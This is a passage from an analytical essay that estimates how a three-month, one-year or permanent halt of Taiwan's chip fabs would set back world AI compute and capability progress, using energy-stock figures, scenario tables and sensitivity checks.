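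Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but not quickly. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) relays reports that Intel's most advanced packaging has a yield of about 90% and Samsung's 2-nanometre process has a yield in the mid-50s. Neither figure measures the company's spare capacity for AI chips. A designer also needs years to get a chip working on a new process, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC's 3-nanometre fab in Japan is not expected to open until 2028.

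The calculation assumes that 5% of planned AI chip output continues during a three-month halt and 10% during a one-year halt. Both percentages are guesses. Chinese manufacturers would make some of these chips, and Intel, Samsung and smaller packaging firms would have to provide the rest.

### How long Taiwan could keep its fabs running

A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. In 2025, Taiwan generated 48% of its electricity from gas, 35% from coal and 13% from renewables, according to CSIS. It imports nearly all its gas and coal, and it closed its last nuclear reactor that May. Coal stocks would last 40 days at normal use, but EIA's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026) puts gas stocks at only 10 to 11 days. The island also holds about 140 days of crude oil, but oil generates only 1% of its electricity.

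Estimates of how long the lights would stay on differ enormously. Domino Theory's *how long taiwan can keep its lights on* quotes an adviser to an opposition lawmaker who gives Taiwan less than a month, an expert who expects at least 40 days, and a climate researcher who thinks it could last a year with rationing. A simple calculation shows that all three could be right. Measured in days of total electricity use, the stored gas and coal come to:

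11 × 0.48 + 40 × 0.35 ≈ 19 days

Renewables would keep supplying 13% of normal demand. If Taiwan used electricity at the normal rate, its stored fuel would last about 22 days, but shortages would begin when the gas ran out on day 11. If it cut use to 60% of normal, the fuel would last 41 days. To make the fuel last a year, Taiwan would have to cut use to about 18% of normal.

TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, so in a year-long blockade it would need half of the electricity the island had left. The government would probably close the fabs long before then to keep hospitals and water pumps running. According to Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026), the legal minimum for gas stocks will rise from 11 to 14 days by 2027, but three more days of gas would add only about a day and a half of total electricity.

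The 2026 Iran war tested Taiwan's gas supply, though far less severely than a blockade would. Qatar had supplied a third of the island's liquefied natural gas. In March, Zuhair's *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a ‘Black Swan’ For Chips* relayed a warning from Barclays that the shortage could disrupt TSMC. Taiwan spent an extra $620 million on replacement cargoes, and TSMC's sales kept growing. A blockade would stop replacement cargoes and chemicals from arriving and finished chips from leaving, so the calculation allows no buffer.

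### Three scenarios and the output they remove

| | Three-month stoppage | One-year halt | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the fabs | Intact | Repairable | Destroyed |
| Return to full output | Over 2 months | Over 6 months | Other countries rebuild over 5 years |
| Output outside Taiwan | 5% of planned output | 10% of planned output | 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the world's output rate before the halt, in successive years |
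| Equivalent length of a complete halt in Taiwan | 4 months | 15 months | No end |

If anything, the restart times are optimistic, since Samsung's simpler Texas fab took more than a month to recover from its 2021 power cut. The rebuilding schedule is based on new fabs taking two to four years to build and some companies speeding up projects they have already begun.

The working rule for lost output gives 0.95 × (3 + 1) = 3.8 months of production for the short stoppage and 0.90 × (12 + 3) = 13.5 months for the one-year halt. These figures understate the loss because chip production would otherwise have grown.

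To allow for that growth, this estimate sets the compute stock at the start of 2027 to 100 units and assumes it would have tripled every year. (If the stock also tripled in 2026, 100 units equal about 60 million H100-equivalents.) The three-month stoppage then removes 42 units, or 21% of the output planned for 2027. The one-year halt removes 265 units, made up of 90% of the output planned for 2027 and 14% of the output planned for 2028. Permanent loss removes 97% of the output planned for the first three years.

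The next table shows the compute stock in each case. "On time" means output returns to its old path after the restart. "Late" means the halt also delays Taiwan's new factories, by four months in the shorter scenario and 15 months in the longer one.

| Compute stock | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Three-month stoppage, expansion on time | 258 | 858 | 2,658 |
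| Three-month stoppage, expansion late | 213 | 638 | 1,913 |
| One-year halt, expansion on time | 120 | 635 | 2,435 |
| One-year halt, expansion late | 120 | 295 | 886 |
| Permanent loss | 111 | 132 | 173 |

After a one-year halt, expansion is much more likely to be late. Builders could not finish new Taiwanese fabs during a blockade, and TSMC would need many of its engineers to repair the old ones. A three-month stoppage might or might not delay expansion.

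### How far capabilities fall behind

The lower figure in each range below assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute, so the delay is half the compute lag. The upper figure comes from the proportional model, in which the delay equals the whole lag.

| Months behind the old schedule | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month stoppage, expansion on time | 0.8–1.6 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.2 |
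| Three-month stoppage, expansion late | 1.9–3.8 | 1.9–3.8 | 1.9–3.8 |
| One-year halt, expansion on time | 5–10 | 1.9–3.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| One-year halt, expansion late | 5–10 | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| Permanent loss | 5–11 | 10–21 | 15–30 |

For the three-month stoppage, the lower figures are the better guide to the delay at first. If new factories are late, the delay gradually moves towards the upper figure because fewer experiments are run.

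If Taiwan's fabs were permanently lost, AI systems in January 2030 would be about as capable as they would otherwise have been in October 2028, or in July 2027 under the proportional model. The October 2028 estimate requires algorithms to improve at full speed for three years while the stock of chips less than doubles, which seems optimistic. The July 2027 estimate leaves out the effort that researchers would put into methods that need less compute. A delay of around two years by 2030 is a reasonable central guess.

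By January 2032, the delay from permanent loss would be 23 to 47 months if compute had otherwise kept tripling each year. This estimate is much less reliable because it assumes the stock would have grown 243-fold in five years. If compute would otherwise have only doubled each year, the compute lag in January 2030 would still be about 30 months, but the lower estimate of the capability delay would fall from 15 months to 12 because algorithms would account for more of normal progress.

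The figures are for the whole world. A developer that doubled its share of the world's chips would recover nearly eight months of lost growth. Judging by their shares at the end of 2025, the five leading developers could all double their shares only by taking most of the chips everyone else was using.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the delay three years after a permanent loss and 15 months after the start of the one-year halt. In the calculation, output returns to normal at 15 months because the six-month restart counts as three more months of complete closure.

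| Assumption | One-year halt, months | Permanent loss, months |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 6–12 | 15–30 |
| Twice as much output from outside Taiwan | 5–10 | 13–26 |
| No AI chips packaged outside Taiwan for the first two years | 8–15 | 16–32 |
| AI chips last three years instead of six | 7–13 | 19–39 |

The estimated delay varies most with how far algorithmic progress depends on compute. Changing this assumption alone doubles the delay in the permanent-loss scenario from 15 months to 30. The delay would be 10 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year regardless of compute, and 28 months if 88% of algorithmic gains appeared only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for pre-training up to 2023.

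Packaging matters more in the one-year halt than in the permanent loss. Without packaging outside Taiwan, American logic wafers could not be used for AI until Taiwan reopened, and the compute lag would rise from 12 months to 15. After a permanent loss, the chips missing from the first two years would be few compared with what new factories could make later.

Chip lifetimes hardly affect the estimate in the three-month case, but over three years they affect it more than a doubling of output elsewhere would. If chips lasted only three years, every chip installed before 2027 would be out of use by January 2030, and the world would have less compute than when the halt began. Evidence from cloud companies suggests that chips last longer than that, and owners would have strong reason to keep old ones running.

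The date of the halt matters too. By 2029, TSMC should be packaging chips in Arizona, so more production could continue without Taiwan. But Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, considers 2028 and 2029 the most dangerous years for an energy blockade, partly because Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Taiwan's state power company also expects its spare night-time generating capacity to fall to about 8% in those years, against a target of 15%. Webster wants Taiwan to spend about $10 billion on two gigawatts of diesel generators in the north, which could keep hospitals and telephone networks running for around five months. He doesn't propose using them to run fabs.

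### How the estimate compares with published views

Most published estimates for a Taiwan conflict are monetary. *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, from the partisan American outlet The Western Journal, cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium thinks industries that use chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. Both figures include cars and ordinary electronics, which need chips that more countries can make. They are consistent with a severe shock to AI, but they don't show how long it would last or how much it would delay AI progress.

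Some commentators expect a much longer collapse, with world chip production falling to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. They argue that nobody could quickly replace Taiwan's engineers and specialised suppliers. Even with no new AI chips from anywhere, compute in January 2030 would be only six months further behind than in the permanent-loss scenario (36 months rather than 30). The difference would be larger by 2033. Nearly all the chips working at the start would be gone by then if they last six years, whereas in the central case other countries would be matching the world's output before the halt. The 15-year prediction looks too pessimistic because Arizona and South Korea also have leading-edge production, although those fabs buy some of their inputs from Taiwan.

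Stratechery accepts the danger of an attack but argued in January 2026 that TSMC was also putting AI companies at risk by investing too cautiously, and that this was already costing them money. After two years of lower capital spending, TSMC invested $41 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive expected the new spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

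Suppose TSMC's caution holds compute growth to 2.5-fold a year when it could have been threefold. After three years, compute would be six months behind where it could have been. Permanent loss of Taiwan would put it 30 months behind, so a one-in-five chance of that loss over the same three years would cause the same expected delay. If the chance is lower, TSMC's caution is the greater concern, as it is for Stratechery. The 2.5 is an invented figure, and the comparison depends heavily on it. At 2.8-fold growth, the lag would be about two months, and the two risks would be equal at about an 8% chance of losing Taiwan.

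Stratechery also argues that only competition from Samsung or Intel would push TSMC to invest more, and that such competition is the most likely way for chip production to spread beyond Taiwan. The estimate suggests that this spread would have a limited benefit. Doubling output outside Taiwan shortens the compute lag from a permanent loss of Taiwanese production by four months, but still leaves a lag of more than two years.

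In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Lawfare, 2025), Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that China might one day attack Taiwan partly to stop the flow of chips to the United States, though they stress that politics would matter more to Beijing. They don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, so China would gain most by acting before then. TSMC's later plans fit that date, since a complete packaging line may not open in Arizona until 2029.

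The estimate gives less support to their suggestion that a disruption could let China catch up or pull ahead. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and an attack on Taiwan would leave American data centres working. Even if every other country's stock stopped growing while China's tripled each year, China would need about two years and eight months to catch up. If its stock only doubled each year, it would need more than four years. A blockade of a few months could not close that compute gap, though a permanent loss of Taiwan's chip production might. China could catch up sooner in capability if its researchers made better use of their chips.

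### What the calculation leaves out

A financial collapse would probably lengthen the delay. Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, has said that a conflict could do more economic damage than the Second World War (NDTV Profit's *Taiwan Strait Conflict Could Have Bigger Impact On Global Economy*). AI companies would have little use for extra money to buy chips while chips were unavailable, but the collapse would slow the recovery afterwards if investors refused to pay for new fabs or AI developers had gone bankrupt.

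Emergency state spending would shorten the delay, mainly after a permanent loss. A government could pay for several fabs at once without waiting for customers, and could waive permit requirements. It could not quickly get more lithography machines, because ASML already has orders into 2028. It could do almost nothing about a three-month stoppage, which would end before any new fab was ready.

If a government gave AI priority in wartime, the delay would probably be shorter for the developers it favoured. Officials could give them the output of the surviving advanced fabs, or move chips from ordinary customers to research. But armed forces also need chips and computing power, so other developers might lose some of theirs.

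The loss of engineers would lengthen the delay, perhaps by years if the fabs were destroyed. Much of TSMC's knowledge of how to get good yields is in the heads of engineers who live in Taiwan. Without them, new fabs in Arizona or Japan would open later and waste more wafers. If many engineers escaped, production abroad would recover faster, though Taiwan's own fabs would be harder to restart.

A war could also spread to South Korea or cut its shipping routes. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM there, and Webster notes that the country has limited energy reserves. Without Korean HBM, most of the AI chips that the scenarios expect from outside Taiwan could not be finished, even if logic chips and packaging were available.
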